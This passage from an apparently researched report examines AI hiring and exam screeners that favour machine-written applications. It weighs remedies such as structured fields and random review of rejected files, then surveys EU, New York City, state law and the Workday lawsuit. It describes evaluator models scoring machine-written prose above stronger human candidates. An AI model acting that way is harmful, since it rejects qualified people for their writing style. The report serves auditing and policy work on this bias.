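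In structured fields, applicants enter facts such as years of experience, licenses and software skills, with little room for style. Hoffmann and colleagues' freelancer profiles had a similar fixed layout, and a simple weighted sum of their attributes explained 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores, so a model can evidently score such fields consistently. But the experiment didn't vary who wrote the profiles, so it doesn't show that structured fields remove the preference for machine-written text. Structured fields also put applicants at a disadvantage if their best argument doesn't fit a form, as when someone is changing careers. That disadvantage may have shrunk, at least for freelance coding jobs, where well-tailored proposals no longer predict whether a worker will finish the job.

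Rewriting every application with one model would give them all much the same style. Even a strong self-preference in the evaluator could then affect the results only through what applicants had chosen to mention. The closest evidence comes from Cohen and colleagues' second ticket, which narrowed the gap between applicants with and without AI, but that employer kept whichever version of each résumé scored better. Replacing every original is riskier, because a fact that the model invents or drops could change any applicant's chances. It also removes useful evidence of an applicant's writing ability when the job involves writing.

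Work samples test the job itself, for example by having an applicant answer a customer's complaint. In a 2022 review of research on hiring methods, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation with later job performance at about 0.33 for work samples and 0.42 for structured interviews. These correlations are moderate, but they are based on real job performance, and no such figure exists for the summaries in the résumé tests. Work samples take time for both applicants and staff. If applicants write them at home and a language model marks them, the model could again favor machine-written text.

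Employers need people to review rejected files because they can't otherwise see which good candidates the system missed. Suppose the system rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads 90 of the rejected files, chosen at random. If nine deserved an interview, the system probably missed about 90 good candidates, and plausibly anywhere from roughly 50 to 160. Reviewers will usually find more mistakes per hour in files just below the cutoff, because small differences in score matter most there. They shouldn't know the system's decision, because they may defer to it, as teachers did to grades labeled as AI-generated.

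For most employers, structured fields and a regular review of rejected files look like the best starting point, because neither requires knowing why the evaluator prefers machine text. Instructions and panels are worth adding if an audit shows they work on the employer's own system.

### The EU's AI Act

The law does not yet require employers to check whether their screening systems favor machine-written text. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It places stricter duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and exam scoring among these uses.

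Companies that provide such systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers and schools that use the systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them and tell applicants or students that a high-risk system is involved.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and education, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. One reason was the lack of technical standards, which are meant to give providers a recognized way to comply. European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according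 to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

The new dates also leave a large gap in coverage. A system already on the market before December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, so a private employer could keep an older screening tool for years without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include exam graders in state schools, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a tool would count as a significant change in design. It probably should, since a new model can have quite different preferences.

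Even when the duties apply, they may not cover this preference. The regulation requires providers to detect and correct biases likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A preference for machine-written text doesn't obviously qualify unless it disadvantages a protected group. Pagan and colleagues argue that the Act's checks on high-risk systems could provide a basis for requiring audits of this effect, but they acknowledge that current guidance doesn't address it. The duty to make systems accurate may offer a better argument, since a screener that rejects stronger candidates because of their prose is inaccurate even if it doesn't disadvantage a protected group.

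### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people, or gives them high scores, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't cover age, disability or how applicants wrote their applications. If every group used AI at the same rate, a tool could pass machine-written applications twice as often as human ones and still show equal results across groups.

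*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement. The city could add matched pairs to the required audit without changing the rest of it, since the auditor already has access to the tool.

### State rules in Colorado, California and Illinois

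Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act and replaced it with a narrower law on May 14, 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers employers of any size whose software materially influences a hiring decision, even if a person makes the final choice (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). These employers must give notice that they use such software. If they reject an applicant, they must also explain in plain language what part the software played.

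A rejected applicant can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions. Someone rejected because of their prose would learn that software was involved, but would probably have no right to challenge how it rated their writing.

It is uncertain how soon Colorado will enforce the law. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission by the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the state's attorney general has said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber objects that this promise isn't binding. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is on hold after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier law in court.

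California has two relevant sets of rules. One is the state's new privacy regulations, which take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that human review exempts a system only if the reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every shortlist without reading the files wouldn't meet these requirements.

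Where the rules apply, businesses must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. But a tool that only assesses someone's ability to do the job is exempt from this requirement if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Applicants also have a right to learn how the system processed their information and what output it produced, which could help someone who suspects that a screener scored their writing.

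California's civil rights regulations have applied the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated systems since October 2025. Under these regulations, evidence that an employer did or didn't test for bias is relevant when an applicant sues. This gives employers a reason to keep audit results, even though the regulations don't mention machine-written text.

Illinois House Bill 3773 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. It amended the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, even unintentionally. Employers must also give notice when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion, but neither requirement directly addresses writing tools.

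### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main American test case is against the software company Workday. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports. In May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a group claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

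On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the group. A hearing is due on March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

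One of the disputed features in the case compares a résumé with the job posting. Depending on how it works, it might well reward applicants who have a chatbot tailor their résumé to the posting, though the case isn't about machine-written text.

The dispute also shows how hard such a claim is to prove from hiring records. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Records of which applicants wrote with AI would be even scarcer. Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Comparing pass rates would be more informative.

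If the court holds Workday responsible for its customers' screening, vendors would have a much stronger incentive to audit their systems. They are also better placed to do this than most employers, because they control the prompt and the model.

### When an indirect discrimination claim could succeed

People who write without AI are not a protected group under American or European discrimination law. An employer may generally prefer one style of writing to another, even if the preference is foolish. Pagan and colleagues make the same point about applicants with weaker AI tools, a group that doesn't closely match any race, gender or nationality.

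A claim could still succeed if the preference disadvantaged a group that the law does protect. American lawyers call this *disparate impact* and European ones *indirect discrimination*. In both systems a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of applicants from one ethnic group and 60% from another write with AI. The evaluator passes 40% of machine-written applications and 20% of human ones, and the two groups are equally qualified. Their pass rates are

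0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%.

The first group passes at 75% of the second group's rate. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination, so this gap would support a discrimination claim. If the evaluator passed only 26% of machine-written applications, the ratio would be about 90%, and the claim would be much weaker. A successful claim therefore needs both a strong preference for machine-written text and a large difference in AI use between the groups.

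The applicant would also have to show that the preference caused the difference in pass rates. A matched-pair audit and a survey of which applicants use AI could together supply that evidence. The employer could then defend the system by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. That would be difficult for a preference about prose when the job involves little writing. Under American law, the applicant could still win by identifying an equally effective, less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt. Structured fields might be such a method. In the EU, the employer would have to show that its method was an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

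The largest known difference in AI use is between age groups. In Pew's 2025 survey, far fewer older Americans than younger ones had used ChatGPT. But federal law is less favorable to age claims than to race or sex claims. An employer can defend a practice by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, though neither ruling binds courts in California, where the Workday case is being heard.

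Federal agencies are unlikely to bring disparate impact cases, because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. The order didn't change the statutes, so individuals can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws.

A disabled applicant may have a simpler route that doesn't require statistics about other applicants. If they can't use a chatbot because it doesn't work with their screen reader, US and EU law generally require the employer to make a reasonable adjustment to its hiring process when asked. Having a person read the application would probably be enough.
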